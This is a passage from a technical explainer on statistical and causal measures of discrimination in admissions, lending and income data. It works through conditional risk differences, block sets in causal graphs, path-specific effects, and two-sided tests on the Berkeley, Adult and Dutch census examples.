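The overall gap is also 0.10, so major explains all of it. If we use test score instead of major, both brackets are zero because 60% of each gender scored low. Test score explains none of the gap, even though it strongly affects admission. An attribute can explain a gap only if it differs between the groups and also affects the decision.

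When a university does discriminate, the analyst has to choose p\*. Žliobaitė and colleagues recommend the simple average of the two groups' admission rates in each programme. In their example, where 41% of men and 19% of women are admitted overall, this average is 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. The explained difference is then 0.12, which leaves 0.10 of the 0.22 unexplained, equal to women's disadvantage in each programme.

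Using the rate at which each programme actually admitted its applicants, 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science, would count some of the discrimination as an explanation. Medicine's rate is low partly because most of its applicants were women and the university discriminated against them. These rates would explain 0.156 of the gap and leave only 0.064 unexplained. The simple average avoids this problem, but it relies on Žliobaitė and colleagues' assumption that the decision-maker scores each candidate objectively, then adds a fixed amount for men and subtracts the same amount for women. If the university had instead treated men correctly and marked down only women, the men's rates would be the right choice for p\*.

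With the simple average, the formula can be rearranged into a weighted average of the conditional risk differences:

unexplained difference = Σ ½ ( p(z | s0) + p(z | s1) ) × RD(z)

For the six Berkeley departments, the unexplained difference is −0.036, a small advantage for women. Nearly all of it comes from department A, and the gaps in the other five almost cancel out. The difference would be −0.014 with the departments' actual admission rates as p\*. Because gaps in opposite directions cancel, the unexplained difference can be zero even when some conditional risk differences are not. Anyone who reports the single figure should therefore also report the separate gaps.

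### Removing the whole gap

Žliobaitė and colleagues developed the measure because earlier methods for correcting models tried to close the overall gap completely, which can cause the reverse discrimination they warn about. If the university in the admissions table closed its gap by raising women's admission rate by five points in each major and lowering men's by five, it would admit 42% of each gender overall. Computer science would admit 37% of women and 27% of men, and electrical engineering 57% of women and 47% of men. Men's admission rate would be ten points lower than women's in both majors, where previously there was no difference.

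The paper also uses pay as an example. In its summary of the Adult census data, men work an average of 42.4 hours a week and earn $30,400 a year, while women work 36.4 hours and earn $10,900. A model that assigned both groups an average income of about $20,000 would give men less per hour than women. But the difference in hours explains little of the income gap. Men work about 16% more than women and earn nearly three times as much, so a correction that allowed for hours would still have to remove most of the gap.

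Whether it is wrong to close the whole gap depends on whether one accepts women's and men's different choices of major as a justification for part of it. If the university considered that difference an injustice that it ought to offset, it might defend the new admission rates as affirmative action. The formula separates the explained part of the gap from the unexplained part, but it does not show that the explained part is fair.

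### Explanatory and proxy attributes

Redlining shows why the choice of attribute matters. The majors in the admissions table could instead be two districts of a segregated city, and the genders could be Black and white loan applicants. The bank lends to 32% of applicants in the northern district, where three quarters of the Black applicants live, and to 52% in the southern district, where three quarters of the white applicants live. Within each district it treats Black and white applicants alike. As before, the overall gap is 0.10 and both conditional risk differences are zero, so district appears to explain the whole gap. But if the bank lends less in the north because Black people live there, district is a proxy attribute and does not explain any of the gap.

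People accept an explanatory attribute, but not a proxy, as a legitimate reason for different decisions. Both are correlated with the group and with the decision, so no statistical test on the records can tell them apart. Žliobaitė and colleagues say that the law or experts in the field have to decide which attributes are explanatory, and they assume that the recorded decisions contain no redlining. If the decisions do contain redlining, their formula counts it as an explanation.

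Many attributes are partly explanatory and partly proxies. A postcode, for example, may indicate both an applicant's race and the value of the house that secures the loan. Žliobaitė's survey therefore allows acceptance rates to differ between neighbourhoods only as far as legitimate characteristics justify. If property values justified a difference of 8 percentage points between the two districts instead of the actual 20, the explained difference would be 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04, leaving 0.06 unexplained. The analyst needs evidence about property values and loan risk to calculate this, because the bank's own lending rates already include the effect of any redlining.

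Relevance to the decision is the usual criterion for accepting an attribute, but it is often disputed. Žliobaitė and colleagues describe a large consultancy that rejected job applicants with criminal records, without intending to discriminate. Criminal records were correlated with race, and the court found the practice discriminatory because a conviction was not relevant to screening applicants. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) point out that in EU law direct discrimination, unlike indirect discrimination, generally cannot be justified by showing that the practice serves a legitimate aim. If a court treats the use of a proxy as direct discrimination, a good business reason for using it may not help the defendant.

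An attribute can also be explanatory for one decision-maker and a proxy for another. Žliobaitė and colleagues simulated a university that favoured men but applied the same standards in both of its programmes, so programme had no effect of its own on admission. They then trained a model on the university's decisions without the applicants' gender. Where women and men tended to choose different programmes, the model learned to use programme in place of gender and admitted fewer people to the one that women preferred.

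### Explanations that may result from discrimination

Even a relevant attribute may result from earlier discrimination. Women may avoid electrical engineering because their schools discouraged them from studying physics, or because they have heard that the department treats women badly. A low grade average may reflect a poor school, and a long list of convictions may reflect heavier policing of one neighbourhood. If one accepts these attributes as explanations, the unexplained difference can be zero even in a society where discrimination strongly affects people's outcomes.

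One reply is that the measure concerns a particular decision-maker. An admissions officer who treats women and men alike when they have the same major and grades is not engaging in disparate treatment, whatever happened in the applicants' schools. This is right about disparate treatment, but the outcome may still be unfair, and the university may still have a duty to change it.

The reply fails when the decision-maker caused the difference in the attribute. Suppose an employer promotes women less often than equally good men but pays everyone in the same grade the same salary. Comparing pay within grades would show no gap, because this comparison counts the employer's discriminatory promotions as a legitimate explanation for lower pay. The analyst should instead compare women and men on what they brought to the job, such as qualifications and experience, or examine promotion decisions separately.

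Berkeley falls between these cases. The applicants chose their departments, but universities decide how many places each department has. Even if each department treated men and women equally, the university could still have provided too few places in the subjects that women wanted to study.

### Conditional demographic disparity

The choice of attributes is also central to a proposal for European law. Wachter and colleagues argue that EU courts have no consistent statistical test for discrimination, which leaves the designers of automated systems free to pick whichever measure makes them look best. They recommend that courts and companies routinely report conditional demographic disparity, which they base on a 2013 paper by Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders. By this measure, there is a disparity within a subpopulation if the protected group makes up a larger share of the people refused than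 of the people accepted.

In the admissions table as a whole, women make up 54% of those refused and 44% of those admitted. Within computer science they make up 75% of both, and within electrical engineering 25% of both, so the disparity disappears. It always disappears exactly when the conditional risk difference is zero, because

share of refused − share of accepted = RD × p(s0) p(s1) / ( p(y+) p(y−) )

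with every term measured inside the subpopulation. But the two measures can differ greatly in size. In Berkeley's department A, the admission rates differ by 20 points, while women's shares of those refused and admitted, 6% and 15%, differ by only 9, because few women applied. The risk difference is easier to interpret as a difference in an applicant's chances.

Wachter and colleagues tested their proposal on the six Berkeley departments. Some European cases have relied on a cruder test, under which the protected group must make up more than half of the people at a disadvantage. Women made up 46% of those refused, so they would have failed this test even though they were only 32% of those admitted. In the paper's average over departments, weighted by number of applicants, women made up 40% of those refused and 42% of those admitted, so the apparent disparity against women became a slight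 one against men.

The paper attributes the differences within individual departments to chance. This is hard to believe for department A. By a standard test, a gap that large would have a probability of less than one in ten thousand if women and men had the same underlying chance of admission. An average over departments is useful, but it is not a reason to avoid investigating a department with a large gap.

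Wachter and colleagues want judges to decide, case by case, which attributes to condition on and how large a disparity is acceptable. They do not claim their measure can establish illegality. They also warn that anyone who searches every combination of attributes will find some apparent bias by chance.

Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, tested how training a model to equalise the groups' overall rates affects the conditional measure. They expressed both the overall and conditional measures as ratios, with 1 meaning parity. For records of American defendants, they conditioned on the number of earlier convictions. The training constraint raised the overall ratio for gender slightly, from 0.79 to 0.82, but lowered the conditional ratio from 0.83 to 0.58. Žliobaitė and colleagues had warned about this kind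 of side effect. It did not occur for race in a set of law school applications, conditioned on grades, where the overall ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.79 and the conditional ratio from 0.61 to 0.71.

Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues' results for the Adult data are harder to interpret. Without the constraint, the ratio for gender fell from 0.47 overall to 0.13 after conditioning on education. They describe the difference as the part that education explains, but if education explained some of the disparity, conditioning on it should have moved the ratio closer to 1. They also had no legal or subject experts to consult and say they chose all three explanatory attributes arbitrarily, so the conditional figures do not show how much of any disparity a court would consider justified.

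### Conditioning on too little or too much

An analyst who conditions on too few variables may see discrimination where there is none, as with the division by test score, or miss discrimination that exists. The Berkeley figures account for department but not applicants' qualifications. If the women who applied to a department were better qualified than the men, equal admission rates would suggest discrimination against women. Zhang and colleagues give another invented table in which men and women are admitted at equal rates within each major, but at different rates among applicants with the same major and test score.

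Conditioning on too much has the opposite effect and can make real discrimination look justified. Žliobaitė and colleagues tried each attribute in the Adult data in turn as the explanation for the income gap between women and men. Race explained none of it, since it is unrelated to gender. Age and working hours explained some, and the researchers considered both valid reasons for a difference in income. An attribute called "relationship" explained a large part. But its values include "husband" and "wife", which the researchers note clearly capture gender, so conditioning on it comes close to conditioning on gender itself. They leave it to lawyers to decide whether the attribute is an acceptable explanation.

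If an attribute identified gender perfectly, every subpopulation would contain only women or only men, and no conditional risk difference could be calculated. Even with legitimate attributes, the subpopulations shrink quickly as one adds attributes. Ten attributes with two values each make 1,024 subpopulations, many of which may have too few people for a reliable comparison.

Žliobaitė's survey describes two ways to use many attributes without dividing people so finely. One is to cluster people with similar characteristics and treat each cluster as a subpopulation. The other is to estimate each person's likelihood of belonging to the protected group from all their other recorded attributes, then compare people whose estimates fall in the same range. One study cited in the survey used five ranges. Both methods make the subpopulations larger, but the analyst must still choose which attributes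 to include. If "relationship" is included, the estimated likelihood will separate husbands from wives almost perfectly, again leaving hardly any women and men to compare.

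## Using a causal graph to test the choice of subpopulations

Even if everyone accepts major and test score as legitimate reasons for an admission decision, an analyst can divide the applicants by major, by score or by both, and the results may conflict. Zhang and colleagues use a causal graph to decide which divisions are valid. They want the risk difference within each subpopulation to measure only direct discrimination, which they define as the direct causal effect of group membership on the decision.

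A causal graph has a node for each attribute and an arrow from each attribute to every other attribute it directly affects. The arrows can't form a loop. A missing arrow means that one attribute has no direct effect on the other. The graph for the invented university has four arrows:

- gender → admission
- gender → major
- major → admission
- test score → admission

The arrow from gender to admission represents the university treating women and men differently. The path gender → major → admission represents women and men choosing different majors, which admit different shares of their applicants. The analyst needs subpopulations in which the choice of major does not contribute to the gap in admission rates.

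### Open and blocked paths

A path is any sequence of arrows that connects two attributes, whichever way the arrows point. It can make the two attributes statistically related only if it is open rather than blocked. Whether a path is open depends on the attributes in the middle of it and on which attributes the analyst holds fixed by comparing only people who have the same values for them.

- In a chain, such as gender → major → admission, the path is open until the analyst holds the middle attribute fixed. Among applicants to the same major, differences in the choice of major can't affect anyone's chances.
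- In a fork, one attribute affects two others, as family income might affect both a pupil's school and her test score. Holding family income fixed blocks this path too.
- In a collider, two arrows meet, as in major → admission ← test score. This path is blocked until the analyst holds the middle attribute, or one of its consequences, fixed.

The collider is the least intuitive case, but the first admissions table contains an example. In both majors, 40% of applicants have high scores, so major and score are unrelated. Looking only at admitted applicants creates a relation between the two, since 62.5% of those in computer science have high scores, compared with 54% in electrical engineering. Computer science is harder to get into, so admitted applicants with low scores are more likely than those with high scores to have applied to electrical engineering.

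A set of attributes "d-separates" two others if holding the set fixed blocks every path between them. If the graph is correct, the two attributes are unrelated within each subpopulation the set defines.

### The block-set test

To test a set of attributes, Zhang and colleagues delete the arrow from group to decision. They call the set a block set if it d-separates group and decision in the reduced graph and includes no consequence of the decision.

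Deleting the arrow from gender to admission produces the graph of a university that ignores gender. If a set of variables blocks every remaining path between the two, women and men in the same subpopulation would have equal admission rates at such a university. Any gap in the actual records must then come from direct discrimination. If the set leaves a path open, the gap combines the effect of that path with any direct discrimination.

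| Attributes held fixed | Path through major | Block set? | RD in the first admissions table |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | open | no | 0.10 |
| Test score | open | no | 0.10 at each score |
| Major | blocked | yes | 0 in each major |
| Major and test score | blocked | yes | 0 in all four subpopulations |

Zhang and colleagues say that test score is unsuitable on its own because it is unrelated to gender. A better reason, visible in the graph, is that holding the score fixed does not block the path through major. Including test score does no harm if major is also in the set.

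The rule against conditioning on consequences of the decision excludes attributes such as enrolment. Everyone who enrolled had been admitted, so the admission rate among enrolled students is 100% for both genders, no matter how much the university discriminated against women.

### Why one block set is enough

A dataset meets the non-discrimination criterion if the absolute risk difference is below the threshold τ in every subpopulation of every block set. Checking one block set may not be enough, as a second invented table shows:

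| Major and test score | Women: applied | Women: admitted | Men: applied | Men: admitted | RD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, low | 450 | 30% | 150 | 36% | 0.06 |
| Computer science, high | 300 | 50% | 100 | 40% | −0.10 |
| Electrical engineering, low | 600 | 40% | 200 | 45% | 0.05 |
| Electrical engineering, high | 300 | 60% | 100 | 50% | −0.10 |

Both genders have an admission rate of about 38% in computer science and 47% in electrical engineering, so an analyst who checked only {major} would find no discrimination. With τ at 0.05, all four subpopulations defined by both major and score fail the test. The university favours men among low scorers and women among high scorers, and the two gaps cancel out within each major.

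The number of possible block sets grows exponentially with the number of attributes, so checking them all soon becomes impractical. Zhang and colleagues prove that it is enough to check the set of all the decision's direct causes other than group membership, here {major, test score}. The gap in a subpopulation b of any other block set is a weighted average of the gaps in the subpopulations q that the direct causes define:

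RD(b) = Σ P(q′ | b) × RD(q)

q′ stands for the values of the direct causes that b does not specify. For computer science applicants, q′ is the test score. Sixty per cent of them have low scores, so the gap is 0.6 × 0.06 + 0.4 × (−0.10) = −0.004. If every RD(q) lies between −τ and τ, so does any average of them.

The proof has three steps:

1. Once an applicant's gender and the other direct causes are fixed, nothing else that precedes the decision affects her chance of admission. Women's admission rate in computer science is therefore the average of their rates at each score, weighted by the share of women with that score. The same holds for men.
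2. The weights must be the same for women and men. If gender were still related to test score among computer science applicants, there would be an open path from gender through test score to admission, and {major} would not be a block set. With equal weights, subtracting one average from the other gives the formula.
3. The direct causes always form a block set themselves. A path that reaches the decision through one of its direct causes is blocked because that cause is held fixed. A path that reaches it through one of its consequences must contain a collider, since otherwise the arrows would form a loop. Holding the direct causes fixed doesn't open that collider.

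The second step also explains why {test score} fails. Women and men with the same score chose majors in different proportions, so the majors have different weights in their averages.

### The certifying algorithm

The resulting algorithm is short:

1. Find the direct causes of the decision and leave out group membership.
2. For each combination of their values, compute the absolute difference between the two groups' rates of positive decisions.
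3. If any difference is τ or more, stop and report that the data fail.
4. If none is, certify the data as free of direct discrimination.

The first step, building the graph, is the hard one. Zhang and colleagues learn the graph from the data with the PC algorithm, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. The algorithm starts by linking every pair of attributes, then deletes the link between any two it finds unrelated, either overall or among people who share the values of other attributes. It then works out the direction of the remaining links where it can. The researchers add constraints on timing, for example that education can't affect sex or age.

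The PC algorithm took 75 minutes on the Adult census data, but only 52 seconds after the researchers reduced every attribute to two values, as they did for their experiments. With only two values per attribute, two people who count as alike in age or education may differ considerably.

The PC algorithm would also make a mistake on the second admissions table. Women's and men's overall admission rates are both about 43%, so the algorithm would find gender and admission unrelated and delete the link between them. An analyst who relied on this graph would conclude that gender has no direct effect. The certifying algorithm would still find the four gaps, so it is safer to compute them whether or not the learned graph contains an arrow from gender to admission.

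### Missing and misplaced causes

The proof assumes that the graph is correct, but some errors matter more than others. Suppose applicants with high scores were more likely to choose electrical engineering, which adds an arrow from test score to major. Major is then a collider on the path gender → major ← test score → admission. Holding only major fixed opens this path, so {major} is no longer a block set. The certifying algorithm would be unaffected because it also holds test score fixed. It uses only the direct causes of the decision, so errors elsewhere in the graph do not affect it. The serious errors are omitting a direct cause and treating a consequence of the decision as a cause. The second is often hard to rule out in census data, since marriage and income may affect each other.

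Hidden causes are a more serious problem. Suppose electrical engineering admits 80% of strong applicants and 30% of weak ones, whatever their gender, but the records don't show who is strong. If 60% of the women who apply are strong and only 40% of the men, the department admits 60% of women and 50% of men. The RD is −0.10 although the department ignores gender. No set of recorded attributes would remove this gap. Berkeley may have had the same problem. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) describes a causal graph of the Berkeley case that includes the applicants' unrecorded aptitude. It was drawn by Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal graphs.

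Some hidden influences are harmless. Unrecorded essays, for example, create no gap if their quality is unrelated to gender, major and score. *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2017) states the general assumption that the hidden factors behind different attributes are independent of one another. This assumption is hard to meet in admissions, where ability and family background affect subject choice, grades and essays.

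### Harm that travels through a proxy

The certificate covers only direct discrimination. The redlining bank would receive one because district is a direct cause of its decisions, so the algorithm holds district fixed, and the gap within each district is zero. The block-set test can establish whether a set of attributes isolates the direct arrow, but not whether the bank had a legitimate reason to use those attributes.

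Wang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Analysis of Discrimination in Machine Learning*, deal with this by holding explanatory attributes fixed and letting proxies vary. In their example, race affects admission through both major and postcode. They accept major as an explanation for differences in admission and treat postcode as a proxy. The racial gap among applicants to the same major therefore includes the effect of postcode. Because {Major} is not a block set in this graph, the gap no longer measures direct discrimination alone, but a bank or university can't use a proxy to conceal discrimination. Their software lets the user decide which attributes are proxies.

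Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, instead measure direct and indirect discrimination separately. They sort the paths from race to a loan decision into three categories. The arrow race → loan is direct discrimination. Any path through an attribute that the bank has no good reason to use, such as race → postcode → loan, is indirect discrimination. Other paths, such as race → income → loan, are explainable. The effect along a set of paths is how much the protected group's rate of positive decisions would change if those paths, and no others, operated as they do for the unprotected group.

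At the bank with two districts, the direct effect is zero. We find the effect through district by keeping the bank's acceptance rate in each district and giving Black applicants the same distribution across districts as white applicants. Their overall acceptance rate would then be 0.25 × 0.32 + 0.75 × 0.52 = 0.47 instead of 0.37, an effect of 0.10. The whole gap is therefore indirect discrimination if district is a proxy for race, but not discrimination if district is a legitimate reason for the decision.

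If an analyst counts every path as discriminatory and nothing in the graph causes group membership, the effect equals the ordinary risk difference for the whole population.

The path method can miss direct discrimination that the block-set criterion detects. Its formula for the direct effect can be rewritten as an average of the conditional risk differences, weighted by the protected group's distribution:

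direct effect = Σ P(q | s1) × RD(q)

In the second admissions table, this average is −0.002, because the gaps among low and high scorers cancel out. The university would pass with τ at 0.05, although all four subpopulations fail the earlier criterion. The direct effect of sex in the Adult data was also small, at 0.025, which the researchers interpret as no direct discrimination, while the effect through marital status was 0.175. *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (2024) describes a stricter standard for models, under which changing the group must not change the prediction at any combination of the other attributes.

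Some indirect effects can't be estimated even with a correct graph. Suppose income affects loan decisions directly, which is acceptable, and also affects where people can afford to live. To isolate the path race → income → postcode → loan, one would have to imagine an applicant who has a white person's income when she chooses a home and a Black person's income when the bank assesses her. No records can contain such an applicant. An attribute in income's position is called a "recanting witness". The direct effect never has this problem, because no attribute lies between group and decision on the direct path.

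### Whether sex or race can be a cause

Some critics reject the graph's first arrow. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that a causal graph treats sex as a trait that exists independently of its effects, like having attached earlobes. The graph also treats each arrow as a separate mechanism, so the pattern of women's department choices could change while sex kept its meaning and its other effects. They think this misunderstands sex as a social category. In their view, part of what being a man or a woman means in our society is that more men than women apply to mathematics and that people regard it as a male subject. This "constitutes" the category and is not an effect of it.

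They compare this to religion. Belief in the resurrection is part of what Catholicism is, so neither causes the other. Some Catholics reject papal infallibility, but it makes little sense to ask what effect Catholicism would have without any of its doctrines. This matters morally because sex has a social meaning that earlobes lack. A university that rejected people with attached earlobes would be acting irrationally, but it would not commit the particular wrong of sex discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that if this wrong depends on patterns such as department choice, there is little justification for separating the direct effect of sex from the indirect ones. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) concludes that no counterfactual test can detect discrimination without a moral theory of how people in the category ought to be treated.

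One reply is to define the cause as race as the decision-maker perceives it, as Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) do in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*. In their example, a prosecutor reads police reports and decides whom to charge. A researcher could in principle change the stated race at random and compare the charging rates. Under this definition, an analyst may hold fixed any attribute that was settled before the decision-maker perceived the person's race. A police officer's racial bias may have influenced the arrest and the report, but both were complete before the prosecutor read the file, so the analyst may hold them fixed. Similarly, applicants choose a major before an admissions officer sees their gender, so an analyst of the officer's conduct may hold major fixed.

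Without an experiment, this approach requires that, among arrested people with the same recorded characteristics, perceived race is unrelated to how the prosecutor would treat them under either description. The condition would fail if prosecutors read witness statements that the researcher lacked and white suspects' files contained more of them. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo object in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* that when there is confounding, the condition holds only if the bias from selecting arrested people exactly cancels the bias from omitted variables. Their objection is strong when the decision-maker sees much that the data omit, as a police officer does in the street. It is weaker when a prosecutor works only from a file that the researcher also has, because earlier bias can then affect the charge only through the file's contents.

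Weinberger (2023) notes in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that many experiments change a signal of race, such as a name, rather than race itself. He thinks such experiments are compatible with the view that race is socially constructed, though deciding what counts as a signal of race takes sociological and moral judgement. In a later article, *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann question whether the effect of perceived race is the same as disparate treatment.

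These replies support a narrower claim than the one the critics attack. A conditional risk difference can help answer the factual question of whether an admissions office would respond differently to the same file if it listed a different gender. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one can vary such details for an individual. Their objection applies to anyone who treats the answer as a complete account of sex discrimination.

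### Working with an uncertain graph

Recent studies suggest that analysts should have little confidence in a single learned graph. Ten attributes allow 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs, according to *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026), and many of them fit the same data equally well. For example, analysts can't distinguish A → B → C from A ← B ← C using records alone.

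In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) compared learned graphs with one they drew up with a medical expert for 299 heart failure patients. The PC algorithm recovered 7 of the expert graph's 27 links and added 4 others. The estimated direct effect of gender on death was −6.9% with the expert's graph and +3.2% with a learned one, though neither was distinguishable from zero. The sample was small, the outcome, death, is not a decision, and the expert's graph contained loops, so the study can't show which estimate was closer to the truth. But it shows that the sign of a direct effect may depend on the graph. Methods also disagree on the much larger Adult dataset. *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring* (2025) reports that PC found one direct and 32 indirect paths from age, sex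 and race to salary, while another standard algorithm found two direct and five indirect paths.

Valério and colleagues therefore audit a model against many graphs. They repeatedly resample the data and learn graphs from each sample, under any constraints the analyst sets. For each graph, they estimate how often the model's prediction would change if a person belonged to the other group and the attributes that depend on group changed accordingly. They then report the range of results. On the Adult data with no constraints, the audit pointed to no discrimination, but with high uncertainty. When they ruled out arrows into sex, race, age and native country, it found, with high confidence, discrimination against women.

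These constraints are hard to dispute, but a wrong one can produce false confidence. In an artificial dataset with only two attributes besides group, about 58% of negative predictions became positive when the researchers changed the group. Forbidding the arrow from group to one of the attributes reduced this to less than 1% for all three models they tested, with little apparent uncertainty. The reported range covers only the graphs the analyst allows.

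Another approach, in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026), uses a graph of clusters of variables, which is easier to estimate than a graph of individual variables. Several sets of clusters may be candidates for adjustment, so the method trains a model to reduce the largest disparity that any of these sets gives.

Valério and colleagues assume that there are no hidden common causes, so an audit like theirs needs a separate check for them. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) examines how a finding would change as the strength of a hidden common cause increases. In an example where sex directly affects the outcome, the estimated direct effect was 0.204, and the lower bound stayed at or above 0.172 across all the strengths considered, well above the 0.05 threshold. If the estimate were 0.06, a much weaker hidden cause could bring the lower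 bound below the threshold.

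## Absolute values and discrimination against either group

The certifying algorithm rejects a dataset if the gap in any subpopulation reaches τ, whichever group does worse. Zhang and colleagues give a short reason for this. To avoid reverse discrimination, they do not fix which group is the protected one, so they test the absolute value of the risk difference:

- One-sided test: a subpopulation fails if RD ≥ τ.
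- Two-sided test: a subpopulation fails if |RD| ≥ τ, which means RD ≥ τ or RD ≤ −τ.

With women as the protected group and τ at 0.05, all six Berkeley departments pass the one-sided test, because the largest gap against women is 0.04, in department E. Department A fails the two-sided test because its admission rate was 20 percentage points higher for women than for men. If the analyst had labelled men as the protected group, department A would have failed both tests. The two-sided result does not depend on which group is labelled as protected, so the test suits an analyst who doesn't know beforehand which group is at a disadvantage. The same threshold works in both directions because the RD, unlike a ratio, has the same scale in both.

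The choice matters more when a model is trained to pass the test. A model that only has to keep its RD below 0.05 can comply with an RD of −0.30, which heavily favours the protected group. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2018), in *Fairness-aware Classification*, criticise an earlier training method that limited a ratio in only one direction and therefore "cannot avoid reverse bias". They impose two limits instead, RD ≤ τ and −RD ≤ τ. An approximation that makes one limit easy to optimise makes the other hard, so they use a different approximation for each.

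In their work on path-specific effects, Zhang and colleagues also claim direct discrimination if the effect exceeds τ in either direction, but the two directions need separate calculations. Suppose department were the only other direct cause of admission at Berkeley. The effect of treating women as men would then average the gaps between men's and women's admission rates in each department, weighted by where women applied, while the effect of treating men as women would weight them by where men applied. Treating women as men would hardly change women's admission rate, but treating men as women would raise men's by about seven points because so many men applied to department A, so taking the absolute value of the first effect would miss the second.

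### Gaps that cancel

In the second admissions table, women and men have nearly equal admission rates overall and in each major, and the gaps appear only when the analyst also divides applicants by test score:

| Major and test score | Applicants | RD | Who does worse | Women admitted if they had men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, low | 600 | 0.06 | women | 27 more |
| Computer science, high | 400 | −0.10 | men | 30 fewer |
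| Electrical engineering, low | 800 | 0.05 | women | 30 more |
| Electrical engineering, high | 400 | −0.10 | men | 30 fewer |

If the university admitted women at men's rates, it would admit 57 more low-scoring women and 60 fewer high-scoring women. That is a net change of three fewer admissions out of 1,650 applications from women, so the overall rates look equal. But admitting a high-scoring woman does not help a low-scoring woman whom the university rejected.

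Zhang and colleagues call the gaps among low scorers clear evidence of discrimination against women. They offer two readings of the gaps among high scorers. The university may be discriminating against men, or it may be rejecting some strong male applicants so that it can refute a claim of discrimination against women, a practice they call tokenism. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) lists "reverse tokenism" among the discriminatory practices that its definition of fairness is meant to prevent. If the university is practicing tokenism, the gap against men is part of a scheme that harms women, and an analyst who looked only for gaps against women would miss that part.

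The figures also allow a more ordinary explanation. A high score raises a woman's chance of admission by 20 percentage points in either major, but a man's by only four or five. An admissions committee that paid little attention to men's scores would produce this pattern without intending to favour anyone. The signs of the gaps show only which group was admitted at a lower rate at each score level, not the reason.

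### Averaging before or after taking the absolute value

With hundreds of subpopulations, an analyst will want a summary figure. If w is each subpopulation's share of all applicants, three candidates always come out in the same order:

|Σ w × RD| ≤ Σ w × |RD| ≤ largest |RD|

For the second admissions table, the figures are 0.002, 0.071 and 0.10. The first is the absolute value of the combined gaps, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. The second combines the absolute values of the individual gaps, so nothing cancels. These two figures are equal only if no gaps run in opposite directions.

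Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification*, use the first figure as the discrimination score for a whole dataset. They call people who share the same explanatory attributes an E-group. They average the signed gaps across E-groups, weighted by group size, and compare the absolute value of that average with a threshold. The second admissions table would easily pass with a threshold of 0.05.

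Their own example shows the same weakness. It has 50 women and 75 men, and 20% of each have a high income. *FairMod* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019) repeats the example and identifies the two E-groups as the public and private sectors. In the public sector, 31% of women and 9% of men have high incomes. In the private sector, 5% of women and 29% of men do. The risk differences, men minus women, are −0.22 and 0.24. Liu and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their signs are reversed. The dataset's score is about 0.01, while the average absolute risk difference is 0.23.

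Liu and colleagues test each E-group separately as well as the average. If every group passes, the average must pass too, so an analyst who has tested every group learns nothing more from testing the average. But the average can pass even when some groups fail, so testing only the average can miss gaps of any size.

Liu and colleagues disagree with Zhang and colleagues about gaps inside an E-group. They construct a group with an RD of zero that splits into two parts. In one part, every woman and no man gets the good outcome, and in the other the result is reversed. They conclude that the analyst should judge the E-group as a whole and ignore its parts. This is reasonable if the attribute that separates the parts has nothing to do with the decision, because some attribute will always produce a striking split. It is much less convincing if the attribute is a test score. If the analyst accepted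 only major as explanatory, the second admissions table would show no discrimination by this standard, even though women and men with the same major and score had different chances.

For the same reason, taking absolute values doesn't help if the division is too coarse. Dividing the second admissions table by major alone gives an average absolute gap of 0.002, because the opposite gaps have already cancelled within each major.

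The average absolute gap can hide severe treatment of a small subpopulation. It is also almost never zero, even for a perfectly fair decision-maker, because taking absolute values prevents chance gaps from canceling. The largest gap may come from a tiny subpopulation. In the German credit data, Liu and colleagues found a score of 0.1 for the whole dataset and a gap of 1 in its worst E-group. That E-group contained five people, and all three from one group got credit while the two from the other did not.

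### Two censuses

Zhang and colleagues applied their criterion to two sets of census records, comparing women and men with τ at 0.05. For the Adult data, all nine other attributes were direct causes of income in their causal graph. Each attribute had two values, so together they defined 512 subpopulations, of which 376 contained at least one person. Across these 376, the gap ranged from −0.85 to 0.67. It was above 0.05 in 90 subpopulations, below −0.05 in 49, and between the two limits in the other 237.

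Among women and men with similar characteristics, the gap in the probability of having a high income averaged only 0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.129, more than thirty times the mean. Large gaps in opposite directions must therefore have cancelled out, so the mean alone would hide them. A one-sided test would have counted the 90 gaps against women and none of the 49 against men.

About two thirds of the 139 large gaps were against women. The proportion of women among the people affected could be different, because a subpopulation may contain thousands of people or only a few. The number of records is also uncertain. The paper gives 65,123, but the Adult dataset has 48,842. The difference is exactly the size of the dataset's test portion, 16,281 records, so the researchers may have counted that portion twice.

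Liu and colleagues found a very different pattern in the same dataset. They treated only private-sector work, professional occupation, working hours and university education as explanatory. The average gap between women and men was 0.174, and the gap exceeded the 0.05 threshold in every E-group. Most of the contrast is probably due to the choice of attributes, since Liu and colleagues did not treat marriage or family status as explanatory. A mean near zero may therefore reflect the analyst's choice of explanatory attributes as well as gaps that cancel out.

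The second set of records came from the 2001 Dutch census, where the positive decision is a high-income occupation. Age and education level, the direct causes other than sex, define 12 subpopulations. All 12 gaps ran against women, from 0.062 to 0.435, so their average is 0.222 whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging.

Both datasets fail the two-sided test, although their patterns differ. In the Dutch census, women do worse than men at every combination of age and education, while Adult has large gaps in both directions. A general barrier to women could produce the Dutch pattern, but it could not by itself produce the 49 large gaps against men in Adult.

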